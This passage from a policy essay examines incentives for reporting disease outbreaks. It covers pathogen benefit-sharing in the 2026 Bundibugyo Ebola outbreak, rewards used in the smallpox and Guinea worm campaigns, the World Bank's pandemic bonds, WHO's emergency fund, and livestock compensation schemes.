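Vaccines Europe's *Pharmaceutical industry’s response to the Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* concludes that governments must protect "rapid and open pathogen and data sharing". The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It calls for enforceable conditions on public and charitable research funding and on the sharing of pathogens, samples and data. It wants trial participants and at-risk communities to keep affordable access to a product after its trial ends, and companies to register products early in the countries that hosted the trials.

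An episode in the same epidemic supports MSF's concern. Semafor reported that the US government at first reserved MBP134, an experimental antibody treatment made by a Californian company, for Americans. It later agreed to supply the drug for a trial in the region. If a foreign government keeps a treatment for its own citizens, a country that has already given away samples of its virus has little to bargain with.

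Defenders of conditions also argue that some governments will share nothing without terms they trust. Their main example is Indonesia, which sent WHO a batch of H5N1 viruses in early 2008 after receiving assurances. But China refused to send H7N9 samples abroad even though agreed terms were already in place, which is a reason not to rely on this argument too much.

Both sides can be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that eight of ten countries would ship a new virus within 10 days without conditions, and the other two would refuse. If each shipment needs its own contract and negotiations take 60 days, all ten will ship on day 70. The contract delays the shipment by 60 days if the outbreak begins in one of the eight willing countries, but it secures a shipment that would otherwise never happen if the outbreak begins in one of the other two. If all ten have accepted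 a standard contract beforehand, the virus ships on day 10 wherever the outbreak begins. This is why the PIP Framework has laboratories accept its terms when they join the network. The argument over delay is therefore much stronger against contracts that governments negotiate one shipment at a time than against standard terms, provided that governments honour those terms.

### Securing benefits when a product is approved or sold

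James Love, who directs Knowledge Ecology International, wants to separate benefits from the sharing of samples. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that controlling access gives a country no reliable leverage, because companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere. He adds that restrictions on information hinder the scientific cooperation that produces vaccines, and that tracing which sequence went into which product may be impractical. The legal scholars Michelle Rourke and Mark Eccleston-Turner also question whether countries can obtain a fair share of vaccines by trading access to viruses.

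This view is harder to defend for Bundibugyo virus, because the epidemic was confined to a small part of the world. But Uganda soon became a second possible source. According to WHO, it confirmed an imported case on 15 May, the same day that Congo declared the outbreak. A developer that could not agree terms with one government could have approached the other. Both might have insisted on similar conditions, though, and two neighbours can coordinate more easily than fifty countries.

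Love would impose the duty when a government authorises a pandemic product or allows its sale. A company that wanted to sell a vaccine in Europe, for example, would first have to commit part of its output to WHO, whichever virus or sequence it had used. Scientists could then download sequences and exchange samples without asking for benefits, and nobody would have to prove where a product came from. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have moved in a similar direction for sequence data. Since 2025 they have invited large companies in industries that depend on such data to contribute 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue to a fund. These contributions don't require tracing individual sequences, but they are voluntary.

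The same weakness could affect Love's proposal, because the governments with the most power over manufacturers are those with the largest markets. Many of them also have domestic drug companies and have resisted compulsory terms in the PABS talks. Countries that supply viruses would give up what bargaining power they have and rely on richer states to pass and enforce the laws. If a manufacturer refused to sign with WHO, a regulator would find it hard to withhold the vaccine from its own population, so the duty would have to be in law before a pandemic began. Love's method would be easier to enforce than a claim based on a sample's origin, but governments have to adopt it first, and a country like Congo cannot make them do so.

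### The SARS-CoV-2 sequence

Scientists released the sequence of the new coronavirus from Wuhan in January 2020 without a benefit-sharing contract. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January, and Edward Holmes, an Australian colleague, posted the sequence on a public website on 11 January with Zhang's agreement. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their vaccine two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

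The sequence could have been public sooner. On 3 January China's health commission ordered laboratories not to publish information about the virus without permission, and authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release. So a government delayed the data for reasons of political control, with no benefit terms involved, and two scientists released it without any promise of reward.

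Supporters of open sharing can fairly point to the speed that followed the sequence's release. But the sequence carried no obligation to share what companies made from it, and poorer countries waited many months longer for vaccines than rich ones. That experience is one reason developing countries now want benefit-sharing terms in place before they share. The episode is also limited evidence of how such terms affect sharing, since a scientist in 2020 could release a sequence without knowing how unequal the distribution of vaccines would be.

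### First notice and the need for a foreign laboratory

Most of these delays held up samples or data after other countries had learned of the danger. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, eleven days before the coronavirus sequence became public. The Zika outbreak in Brazil was public knowledge while laboratories were asking for samples.

In Congo, the reported disagreement came weeks after the declaration, and the earlier delay had other causes. NPR's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026) reports that officials began to suspect Ebola in mid-April, and that a laboratory in Bunia tested the first samples on 30 April with a machine that could not detect this species. Officials then sent samples to Kinshasa, but Bonnerot, Kasongo and colleagues report for Reuters that staff had not stored or shipped them properly. Nuzzo (2026), in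 *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, blames the delay on gaps in the system for delivering tests where they were needed, because suitable tests already existed. These events all took place within Congo, so no foreign recipient had to agree to share benefits.

Conditions on samples can still delay a notice when a country cannot identify a pathogen itself. Zaki needed the laboratory in Rotterdam to identify what had killed his patient. If officials must approve a contract before a sample leaves the country, the government may not know what to report until they do. A rule that let countries send samples abroad at once, for identification only, would remove this delay and leave commercial use for later negotiation.

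The proposal that Ramakrishnan reported from the PABS talks would similarly separate notice from samples, with notice due within 24 hours and samples later on request. Neighbouring countries would then get their warning even if a disagreement over terms held up vaccine developers.

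## Cash rewards for reporting cases of smallpox and Guinea worm

In the last years of smallpox, health programmes offered cash to anyone who reported a previously unknown outbreak, and officials raised the amount as the disease became rarer. The campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, still offers such rewards. These are the clearest examples of paying for a report alone, whereas the PIP Framework provides benefits in return for samples and the US agreements make prompt notice one condition among many. However, the money has gone to villagers and health workers, not to governments.

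### How the smallpox rewards grew

By the 1970s the smallpox campaign depended on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, so a hidden outbreak could undo months of work. *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues, 1988), WHO's official history, gives the fullest account of the rewards. According to its chapter *India and the Himalayan Area*, Indian staff first proposed a reward in 1972. Many health officials resisted because they feared people would expect payment for reporting other diseases. Five southern states offered 10 to 25 rupees anyway, after widespread suppression of reports led to an outbreak at Gulbarga. Other states with few cases began offering 50 rupees early in 1974, and the offer became national that October.

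| Place | Start of offer | Reward | Known outbreaks at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | October 1974 | 50 rupees (about US$6) | 2,124 |
| India | January 1975 | 100 rupees (about US$12) | 285 |
| India | July 1975 | 1,000 rupees (US$125) | 2, and no new ones |
| Bangladesh | August 1974 | 50 takas (US$6.50) | 280 infected villages |
| Bhola Island, Bangladesh | November 1975 | 500 takas (US$33) | 1 with an active case |
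| Somalia | March 1977 | 200 shillings (US$32) | None at first |
| Worldwide (WHO) | 1978 | US$1,000 | None |

The early Indian offers had little effect because few villagers heard of them. Health workers were supposed to spread the news, but they kept quiet so they could claim the money themselves. From October 1974, India therefore paid 50 rupees to the person who first reported each new outbreak and another 50 to the health worker who received the report.

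In Bangladesh, only 30% of villagers knew about the reward in April 1975, eight months after it began, according to the history's chapter on *Bangladesh*. In May the programme began paying the first health worker to confirm an outbreak as well as the person who reported it, and by September 70% of villagers knew about the reward. In India, staff interviewed 574,517 people after a national search in April 1975 and found that 61% knew of the reward and its amount. In Somalia, surveys in August 1977 found that 77% of settled people and 70% of nomads had heard of the reward there.

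### Why the price could rise

In one week of early May 1974, searchers in the Indian state of Bihar found 2,658 new smallpox outbreaks. Teams could not contain the outbreaks they already knew about, so one more report made little difference. A year later, India was almost free of smallpox, and an unreported outbreak could have restarted the epidemic.

The total cost also fell as outbreaks became rarer. Paying 1,000 rupees for each of those 2,658 outbreaks would have cost about 2.7 million rupees. In May 1975, India as a whole detected 11 new outbreaks, for which the same reward would have cost 11,000 rupees. India did not offer 1,000 rupees, four months' pay for a labourer, until it had no smallpox left to report.

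The highest reward, 1,000 rupees, was about 4% of the cost of containing a typical outbreak in 1975, which a WHO epidemiologist estimated at about 24,600 rupees, mostly for staff and petrol. The reward would therefore have been worth paying if the report had one chance in 25 of preventing a further outbreak.

Investigating reports cost more than paying the rewards. After July 1975, Indians reported thousands of patients with rash and fever. Health staff investigated every one and found no smallpox. These false alarms were useful because they showed that people were still looking for cases and that the disease had probably gone.

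In 1978 the World Health Assembly extended the same idea to the whole world, offering US$1,000 to the first person to report an active, laboratory-confirmed case of smallpox caught from another person. According to StrategyPage, a military news site, months of searching found no case despite the reward. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 without having paid it.

### Checking claims and preventing abuse

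Each primary health centre in India kept a "rumour register" of patients with rash and fever. A local health officer visited each patient at once, and an epidemiologist then confirmed the diagnosis. If they were unsure of the diagnosis, they treated the illness as smallpox and posted guards at the house. The national reward of October 1974 covered only outbreaks that the authorities did not already know about and that had produced a case within the previous six weeks.

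These rules limited the gain from waiting for a higher reward. A family that hid a case in January 1975 to wait for one could lose the money to a neighbour who reported the case the next day, and the family's claim would expire after six weeks.

Officials were somewhat nervous when they raised the reward to 1,000 rupees, because smallpox was still spreading in Bangladesh and someone might bring a patient across the border to claim the money. This happened once, and staff easily detected it.

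Honest mistakes caused more trouble. In autumn 1975 a Japanese team brought a rapid laboratory test to Bangladesh, and many samples from patients diagnosed with chickenpox tested positive for smallpox. For weeks, staff started and then abandoned containment work. They began to doubt the test when a sample from a boil on a WHO adviser's back also tested positive.

Wages could distort reporting too. During the war between Somalia and Ethiopia, WHO hired local people to search Ethiopian territory near the border. Some of them thought they had to find rumours to justify their jobs. Between August 1977 and February 1978, staff investigated 410 rumours and collected 151 specimens, none of which contained smallpox virus.

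Reporting a case was little trouble for the person who reported it but could cause hardship for the patient, so the programme compensated patients as well as rewarding those who reported them. Somali authorities had traditionally isolated patients in camps, some as far as 100 kilometres from home, and families hid sick relatives to avoid this. The programme then began isolating most nomads near their own encampments. It paid each patient 5 shillings (US$0.80) a day to stay there, and the camps that remained gave patients new clothes when they left. In India, the programme fed and housed beggars with smallpox, who would otherwise have had to keep travelling to earn a living.

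The last naturally acquired case of smallpox shows why both payments were necessary. In October 1977, Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca, suspected that he had the disease but told nobody in authority because he was afraid of the isolation camp. A nurse at the hospital reported him the next day. The reward was available at the time, though the official history does not record the nurse's reasons.

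### Did the money bring the reports?

The best evidence that the reward increased reporting comes from Somalia. Reported smallpox cases rose steeply there in April and May 1977 as news of the reward spread, and in many areas two-thirds of outbreaks were discovered because someone claimed it. In Bangladesh, members of the public reported 55 of the last 119 outbreaks, while surveillance teams found 37.

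The Indian figures are less impressive. The share of detected outbreaks reported by the public rose from about 7% in the first half of 1974 to 10% in the second half and 11% in early 1975, but it had already risen from 3% to 7% before the national offer began. In the states where smallpox was no longer established, the public's share rose from 15% to 29% and then 36%. Some of these states had been offering rewards since early 1974 or earlier.

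This evidence doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. India offered the reward everywhere at once, so there were no districts without one for comparison. In Somalia the number of field staff grew from 138 in March 1977 to 1,694 in May, and the epidemic was also growing. Searchers also told people about the reward as they went from house to house. In Bangladesh the searches did more to publicise the reward than to find outbreaks directly, so it would make little sense to estimate the effects of the searches and the reward separately there.

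The health workers' behaviour is better evidence that money mattered. They concealed the offer when they could gain by doing so. In Bangladesh, public awareness of the offer more than doubled within five months after the programme began paying health workers too, although repeated searches must have contributed. A villager may have been willing to report a case without a reward, but only after hearing that the authorities wanted to know.

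### Guinea worm

A Guinea worm can grow a metre long, and it emerges through the skin about a year after a person drinks contaminated water. There is no vaccine, and no drug kills the worm. If the patient steps into a pond to relieve the pain, the worm releases larvae that can infect others. Programmes therefore try to investigate every rumour within 24 hours. The Carter Center, the American charity that leads the campaign, estimates that there were 3.5 million cases in 1986. It counted ten in 2025: four in Chad, four in Ethiopia and two in South Sudan. Several hundred animals, most of them dogs, also carried the worm that year.

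Chad has paid about US$100 for a report of a human case of Guinea worm and about US$20 for a report of an infected dog. The dog's owner must also keep it tied up until the worm is out, and feed it more than usual because it can't find food for itself. The smaller payment therefore rewards the report and partly compensates the owner for containing the dog.

Chad introduced the payment for reporting infected dogs in 2015. It recorded just over 100 infected dogs in 2014, about 500 in 2015 and more than 1,000 in 2016. But Chad was also extending active surveillance to many more villages in those years, so, as with the smallpox figures, the effect of the payment can't be separated from the effect of wider surveillance. The true number of infections may also have changed.

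Laboratories examine the worms that people hand in, because other parasites can look similar. A false claim therefore requires a visit and a test but seldom earns a reward. Fairness to the village volunteers is a harder problem. They do much of the searching, usually without a salary, and one who has visited the same houses for years may resent seeing a neighbour receive US$100 for one report. Paying both, as India did for smallpox, would reduce the resentment but double the cost of each confirmed case.

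The government's interests differ from the villager's. One confirmed case of Guinea worm can bring a villager US$100, but it can also set back the country's certification as free of the disease by years, because WHO first requires at least three years of good surveillance with no local transmission.

### Officials who hid outbreaks while villagers could claim rewards

The rewards for villagers did not stop officials from hiding smallpox. In Bangladesh, the Secretary of Health worried about the country's image and required senior staff to promise to resign if anyone found a case after a certain date. Staff responded by suppressing reports, a problem that lasted until April 1975. The 50-taka reward had been in place since the previous August, but it gave villagers a much weaker reason to report cases than the threat of losing their jobs gave officials to hide them. That summer, investigators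 discovered that a medical officer on Bhola Island had failed to report outbreaks he knew about, and in the autumn they found more suppression there.

India's officials also had an economic motive. According to the University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic*, nobody wanted to admit to an outbreak because of its economic effects. WHO wrongly counted Iran, Iraq and Somalia as free of established smallpox because their governments had suppressed reports, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history.

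Somalia is the best-documented of the three. In 1976 officials registered 34 smallpox patients at the hospital in the capital, Mogadishu. An unofficial register, which WHO did not see until 1978, listed more than 500. WHO staff proposed a public reward for reporting cases in autumn 1976, but the Somali authorities did not accept it. A government that wants to hide an outbreak can block rewards for reporting it.

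The health minister also tried to bargain. In November WHO approved US$350,000 for a search of southern Somalia. The minister asked for US$2 million and later insisted that no search could begin for less. WHO considered this exorbitant and did not have the money. In January 1977 a Somali member of WHO's Executive Board agreed to the search for the original US$350,000, and it started in late March. The minister's demand had brought in no extra money and had delayed the search by about two months, while the disease was spreading unrecorded outside the capital. WHO spent almost US$2.2 million on smallpox in Somalia that year, more than the minister had demanded, largely on an epidemic that an earlier search might have kept small.

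Money was probably not the main reason Somali officials concealed the outbreaks. Somalia was close to war with Ethiopia, and the officials resented the prospect of their country becoming the last infected one in the world. No payment persuaded them to send the first specimens to WHO in September 1976. Fenner and colleagues suggest that three events did. WHO had written that it might soon announce the world's last case. A WHO adviser to the Ethiopian programme, whom Somali border police had detained, convinced officials that Ethiopia's campaign was better than they had thought. Smallpox had also reached Mogadishu. Somalia would have been severely embarrassed if WHO had announced the end of smallpox and someone had then found it there. Fear of exposure led officials to report, as a reward might have done, but only months after the outbreaks had begun.

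When the government finally allowed the search, it asked that staff not document earlier outbreaks. This worked as a kind of amnesty, since officials could report new cases without having to account for old ones. But it also meant investigators could not establish how the hidden outbreaks were connected to one that had spread to Kenya.

Local concealment continued even after the ministry changed its instructions. In one village, people with fresh scars surrounded Abdul Gadir El Sid, a Sudanese health worker, but everyone denied having seen smallpox. He deliberately drove his car into deep mud, and four of the crowd who came to help push it out had the disease. According to a field worker's account in Global Health Chronicles, intense surveillance and public participation revealed what the national authorities had tried to hide.

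In May 1977 the UN's disaster relief office offered to appeal for aid if Somalia officially declared its smallpox epidemic a disaster. The government did so within two days, and donors gave about US$400,000 within a week of the appeal. The offer was the closest the eradication campaign came to rewarding a government for a declaration. But WHO already knew about the epidemic, so the offer prompted a public request for help rather than the first warning.

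### Paying a government instead of a villager

A villager who reported a neighbour's rash gave up almost nothing and might earn several months' wages. The villager's T in the earlier reporting inequality was close to zero, so a small reward was enough. A government that reports an outbreak can lose far more in trade than any health programme would offer, as Peru did over cholera.

Competition between villagers also kept the reward low. Many people could see the same patient, and only the first to report received the money. A government is often the only party able to give an official notice, and it can wait if it expects the reward to rise. India's reward rose over time, but a reward for governments should therefore start at a fixed maximum for each event and fall with every day of delay. For example, a payment of $20 million that falls by $1 million a day would leave $10 million for a government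 that waited ten days. The payer would have to know when the government first detected the event, which could be hard to establish if records are hidden, as a hospital register was in Somalia.

A health officer could usually check a villager's claim by visiting a house, but checking a government's claim may require that government's permission. In Mogadishu, Somali officials at first barred WHO's epidemiologists from visiting patients' homes or questioning patients in hospital. A government would seldom risk trade losses by making a false claim for a small reward, but it might exaggerate an event to get a large sum in disaster aid.

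A villager who reported a case could keep the reward, but a government's reward goes to the treasury, and the minister who approves the report may take the blame for the outbreak. India solved a similar problem with its health workers by paying them too, but a foreign payment to a minister would look like a bribe. It would be easier to protect officials' careers by not punishing those who report promptly and by ending pledges like the one Bangladesh's Secretary of Health demanded.

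Anyone in the world could claim WHO's 1978 reward, so a nurse or laboratory technician could, in principle, have reported a case that their government was hiding. Under the most secretive governments, though, cash would probably not be enough. The person reporting might face prison and would need anonymity, or a safe place to go, more than US$1,000. The 1978 offer provides no evidence on whether people would take that risk, because no natural smallpox was left to report.

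## Emergency funds and livestock compensation: what triggers payment

The smallpox programme could pay a villager after a single confirmed case. Funds for governments pay larger sums, and each pays only when an event meets a set condition, called a trigger. The effect on early warning depends on how the payment changes if a government waits another week. A government has a reason to report at once if the payment shrinks as losses mount, but it gains nothing by hurrying if the payment grows with the number of deaths.

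### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after donors were slow to fund the Ebola response in West Africa. It covered the world's poorest countries for free. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) describes two sources of money. The cash window held donors' contributions, which a steering body could release at its discretion. The insurance window opened in July 2017 and could pay up to $425 million under fixed rules.

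Most of the insurance came from investors, who bought $320 million of bonds. They would get their money back after three years unless an outbreak met the trigger, in which case the World Bank would pass some or all of it to affected countries. Meanwhile, they earned high interest. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) gives the rates as 6.9 percentage points above a benchmark for the safer class of bonds and 11.5 points for the riskier one. Another $105 million came through swaps, contracts that worked in much the same way. Class A covered influenza and coronaviruses, and Class B covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases.

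For Ebola, Class B paid nothing until the virus had caused more than 250 confirmed deaths. At least two countries also had to record 20 deaths each, and the outbreak had to be growing at a rate set by a formula. The coronavirus trigger had similar tests for deaths and spread, and it required at least 12 weeks to have passed since the outbreak began.

### Ebola in Congo and the COVID-19 payout

The Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 passed the first threshold within months. In December, *Ebola deaths pass pandemic cat bond trigger*, published by the insurance investment news service Artemis, reported 296 deaths and no payout, because the virus had not crossed a border. It reached Uganda in June 2019. By then Congo had almost 1,400 confirmed deaths, enough to cost Class B bondholders 60% of their money, or $57 million, if at least 20 people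 had also died in Uganda. Only four did, so the investors lost nothing. The outbreak killed almost 2,300 people before it ended in 2020.

The cash window did pay $50 million for this outbreak in 2019, and it had paid $11.4 million in 2018 for a smaller Ebola outbreak elsewhere in Congo. Both payments followed a request from the Congolese government, so a government had to disclose an outbreak before the window would pay. WHO and UNICEF received and spent the money.

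COVID-19 did trigger the insurance, but payment was slow. WHO learned of the first cases on 31 December 2019, and the 12-week rule alone ruled out a payout before late March. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a running record of the bonds, shows that Iran had reported 26 deaths by 27 February, which satisfied the test for a second country. In early April the company that did the calculations found that cases in the covered countries were not yet growing fast enough. Its next report, announced on 17 April, found that they had been growing fast enough since 31 March. On 27 April the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money arrived by 30 September, nine months after the first notice.

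### An outbreak stopped early

The timeline below applies the Ebola rules to an imagined outbreak with invented death counts. In one version the government notifies WHO on day 15, and in the other it waits until day 60.

| Day | Government gives notice on day 15 | Government gives notice on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 deaths; response teams arrive | 4 deaths; nobody abroad knows |
| 60 | 30 deaths; the last patient is in isolation | 90 deaths; response teams arrive |
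| 105 | The outbreak is over | 180 deaths, and 8 in a neighbouring country |
| 150 | The insurance has paid nothing | 260 deaths, 20 next door and cases still rising; the insurance pays $45 million |

The $45 million is 30% of Class B, the first step on its scale. The government that gave early notice saved more than 200 lives and thereby became ineligible for the insurance payment. The rule probably did little to delay warnings, because a health minister is very unlikely to let an epidemic grow for a share of $45 million, but it could not have hastened them either.

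The rule may have had some effect after the first warning. It used WHO's figures, so a government that hid deaths also delayed its own payout. But counting deaths required laboratories, and *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, a 2025 paper by Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, points out that the countries most in need of such money are often the least able to confirm cases.

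### The designers' defence

Madhav and colleagues argue that critics were wrong to blame the trigger when the insurance did not pay for a long epidemic that stayed almost entirely in Congo. The insurance was meant for epidemics in several countries, and the cash window existed for everything else. The World Bank likewise describes the insurance as protection against a worst case.

The complicated conditions also reduced what donors had to pay investors for the risk, because each extra condition makes a payout less likely. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, suggests this was one reason for the growth test, and that another was to give unreliable early case counts time to settle. He thinks that in retrospect the delay and complexity outweighed the benefit.

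The World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 4,653 COVID-19 cases, 0.62% of the world's total, when the insurance paid out. For most of them, the money was therefore not as late as the date suggests. The insurance was also good value for donors, who paid $107.2 million in premiums for a payout nearly twice as large, though this was partly luck. When the bonds went on sale, risk models estimated the chance of any payout at about 5% a year for Class A and 9% for Class B. *Consider inequality*, an article from early in the pandemic, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions for payment.

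The defence holds for the insurance, but the World Bank had raised different expectations. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, said in 2017 that "with the first case" of Ebola, cash would "go right out to try to stop it". Only the much smaller cash window could do that. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, objects that the Bank already had billions in emergency funds and did not need to pay investors interest to have money ready. In a 2019 Nature article, *Pandemic bonds*, Jonas argued that spending on surveillance and laboratories would do more to reduce the danger. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and closed the facility in April 2021.

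A trigger can come much earlier. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments against disasters, designed a policy for Senegal that pays out when a laboratory confirms cases of Ebola or related viruses. This rewards the government for testing and disclosing the result. But a single false positive could release the money, so the insurer may want a second laboratory to confirm the result.

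It is unclear whether governments would respond to a better trigger. Madhav and colleagues think that predictable money can encourage countries to detect and report outbreaks quickly. But in the same paper they doubt that it would increase surveillance much, because payouts are usually small compared with the cost of surveillance and of the trade restrictions that may follow a report. Nobody has tested either view against reporting dates.

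### WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies

WHO officials decide whether to release money from the Contingency Fund for Emergencies by judging the risk, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. They can release it within 24 hours of a request. The fund mostly pays for WHO's own part in the response, such as specialists, protective equipment and laboratory supplies, so little of the money passes through a government's treasury.

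The fund can pay before anyone knows what the disease is. According to WHO's *Allocations*, it released $50,000 in May 2026 to investigate an unidentified respiratory illness in Cape Verde. Larger sums usually follow once a laboratory has identified a dangerous virus.

| Outbreak | Official confirmation | First release | Later releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marburg virus, Tanzania | 20 January 2025 | $50,000, before confirmation | $3 million on 20 January |
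| Sudan virus, Uganda | 30 January 2025 | $1 million on 30 January | $2.4 million by 13 February |
| Ebola, Congo | 4 September 2025 | $500,000 on 3 September | $1.5 million on 8 September |
| Marburg virus, Ethiopia | 14 November 2025 | $300,000 on 13 November | $700,000 on 26 November |
| Bundibugyo virus, Congo | 15 May 2026 | $500,000 on 15 May | $3.4 million on 19 May, shared with Uganda |

WHO released money in Congo in 2025 and in Ethiopia the day before each government announced its outbreak. An earlier warning therefore brings this money sooner but does not increase the amount. In 2026 Congo received its first $500,000 on the day of the declaration. If officials had been able to recognise the virus in March, the money could have come then.

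Tanzania's case looks most like a payment for admitting an outbreak. On 14 January 2025, WHO published a report of suspected Marburg cases. Tanzanian health authorities disputed it, saying five suspected cases had tested negative, according to Health Policy Watch's *Tanzania confirms Marburg outbreak*. On 20 January, the president confirmed the outbreak and WHO's Director-General announced the $3 million. By then, eight of the outbreak's ten deaths had occurred, according to CDC's *Tanzania 2025*. The money may have made the announcement easier, but WHO had already made the suspicion public, so Tanzania had little left to hide. Such help also does not reduce the trade loss T, and $3 million is less than half a percent of what Peru lost over cholera.

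The fund's weakness is that it runs down. In 2024 WHO released $51.5 million and received $22 million in contributions. WHO's annual report, *Contingency fund for emergencies*, shows that in 2025 it released nearly $30 million for 24 emergencies in 40 countries and received $10.6 million. Norway, Ireland and Canada gave 88% of the 2025 contributions, according to WHO's *Contributions*. In the first half of 2026 donors gave or pledged more than $17 million, against releases of just over $10 million, but WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026) still called the balance "critically low". A government deciding whether to report an outbreak cannot be sure how much money the fund will have left, especially if several emergencies have come close together.

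The fund also cannot pay for a large epidemic. It released $3.9 million for the 2026 Ebola epidemic within four days of the declaration, while governments at a September meeting of the G20 and others raised $2.9 billion, according to a headline carried by allAfrica.

### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began work in 2022. It mainly gives poorer countries grants to improve surveillance, laboratories and training before an outbreak. In June 2025 its board also adopted rules for emergencies. The main trigger is WHO's declaration of an international health emergency. Under the Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), the board meets within three weeks of the declaration to decide whether to act. A country with an existing project then hears about the option within a week, has two weeks to apply, and should get an answer one or two weeks later.

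If each step takes the full time allowed, approval comes seven or eight weeks after WHO's declaration. Much of the money would come from the country's own unspent grant, which it could redirect to the response. A government whose early warning kept an outbreak small would normally get nothing extra, as with the vaccines promised under PABS. The Fund's ordinary grants may still lead to earlier warnings by helping countries detect outbreaks.

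### The European Union's share of outbreak costs

Rules on animal disease tie funding more closely to speed. The European Union pays part of its member states' costs for stamping out certain livestock diseases. A government that confirms a disease such as foot-and-mouth must notify the European Commission and the other member states within 24 hours. It must also isolate the farm, slaughter the susceptible animals, disinfect the premises and compensate the owners. The EU contributes only if the government takes the required measures immediately.

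The EU has usually paid 50% of eligible costs, though in 2001 it paid 60% for foot-and-mouth disease. Under the programme that began in 2021, a government must notify the Commission of the disease before applying for the money. It can then include costs from the day it first suspected the disease, if tests later confirm it. A veterinary service therefore has less reason to wait for a laboratory result before it closes a farm.

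The EU may also share the cost of supporting farmers who lose sales because of the resulting trade restrictions, which offsets part of T. Neither the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility nor WHO's fund covered such losses.

It is hard to say how much the money speeds up notification, because EU law requires prompt notice anyway and the Commission can take a government to court. The EU also tends to restrict trade from the affected zone rather than the whole country, so a government has less to lose by reporting. These conditions make a promise of compensation easier to believe than it would be between states with no common court or budget.

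### The United Kingdom's claim after 2001

British vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease at an abattoir in Essex on 20 February 2001. By then the virus had reached at least 57 farms. Investigators traced it to a pig farm in Northumberland, and a court later convicted the farmer of failing to report the disease and of feeding his pigs untreated waste food. The delay came before the government knew about the outbreak, so no payment from Brussels to London could have shortened it. Calling a vet would also have risked exposing the illegal feed, and compensation for the pigs would not have removed that risk.

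The epidemic led to the slaughter of more than six million animals. The UK claimed about £960 million from the EU, and the Commission agreed to pay about £349 million, or 36%. The main dispute was over the prices paid to farmers. In March 2001 the government had introduced generous standard rates so that farmers would accept slaughter without long arguments over value. Farmers could still ask for an individual valuation, so the standard rates became a minimum and valuations rose. The Commission judged that farmers had received, on average, two to three times market value.

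The Commission had good reason to refuse to pay such prices, since the UK was partly spending other countries' money. But a government has to set its compensation rates within days during an outbreak, while the audit comes years later. Fixing prices in advance would protect the EU's budget and let the government know how much it will get back.

### What makes a farmer report

A farmer's best time to report depends on which birds the government pays for. The Netherlands has paid the full value of healthy animals, half the value of sick ones and nothing for the dead. Every death therefore reduces the payment, which is nearly the reverse of the World Bank's insurance. Bird flu can kill most of a flock in days, so the farmer has a strong reason to call a vet at the first sign of illness.

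Officials can weaken that incentive by arriving late. At the start of Britain's recent outbreaks, the government paid only for birds that were still healthy when it culled them. Suppose a farmer with 10,000 hens worth £5 each reports at once. Two days after officials decide to cull, 8,000 hens are healthy, but the team arrives two days later, when only 4,000 are. The farmer receives £20,000, but would have received £40,000 if the team had come two days earlier. *Negotiating security and resilience* explains that the government later changed the rule, and a vet now counts the birds at the cull or within 48 hours of the decision, whichever is sooner. The National Farmers' Union sued over the old rule and won in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling, so many farmers will not have their compensation recalculated.

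Limited evidence suggests that low or unreliable compensation discourages reporting. In Nepal, only 4% of poultry workers in one survey said they usually told the authorities when birds fell sick or died. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices related to avian influenza among poultry workers* links this to fear of losing money in a cull, but also to shame and to not knowing whom to tell. Many workers doubted that compensation would be enough. In Nigeria, according to *Compensation for Avian Influenza Cleanup* (Kanamori and Jimba, 2007), farmers were still waiting for more than $400,000 after culls because the ministry had run short of cash. Their neighbours would have had little reason to trust the official rate, even if it was high.

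*Multifocal Avian Influenza (H5N1) Outbreak* also credits prompt payment at the full market price with encouraging farmers in Israel to report quickly and cooperate with culls. This is a judgement about one country's response, with no comparison group of farmers who were paid less.

Money also has no effect on farmers who see nothing to report. A Cambodian poultry owner quoted in *Role of regulatory capacity in the animal and human health systems* had never heard of H5N1, thought mass chicken deaths were normal for the season, and never told the village vet. Of the three countries in that study, only Vietnam had a formal policy of compensating owners for compulsory culls, but an owner like this one would need to learn that the deaths mattered before compensation could encourage reporting.

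Compensation rates can also be too high. *Economic epidemiology of avian influenza on smallholder poultry farms* (Boni, Galvani and colleagues, 2013) models farmers who choose their flock size and how much to spend on preventing infection. In the model, generous payment for infected birds gives farmers less reason to prevent infection. If large culls also raise the price of poultry, farmers may expand their flocks, and the disease can infect more birds than the cull removes. The model does not include a decision to report, so a rate that is too high for prevention might still bring in more reports.

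Guidance that the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization helped to write in 2006 recommended paying farmers between 75% and 90% of market value, and never more than 100%. At 90%, a farmer with £50,000 of healthy birds loses £5,000 by reporting on the first day, and far more by waiting until half of them are dead. Early reporting saves the farmer money only if the birds would otherwise be lost to disease. A farmer who can quickly sell an infected flock at the market may still do better by not reporting.

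## Moral hazard and political manipulation in emergency assistance

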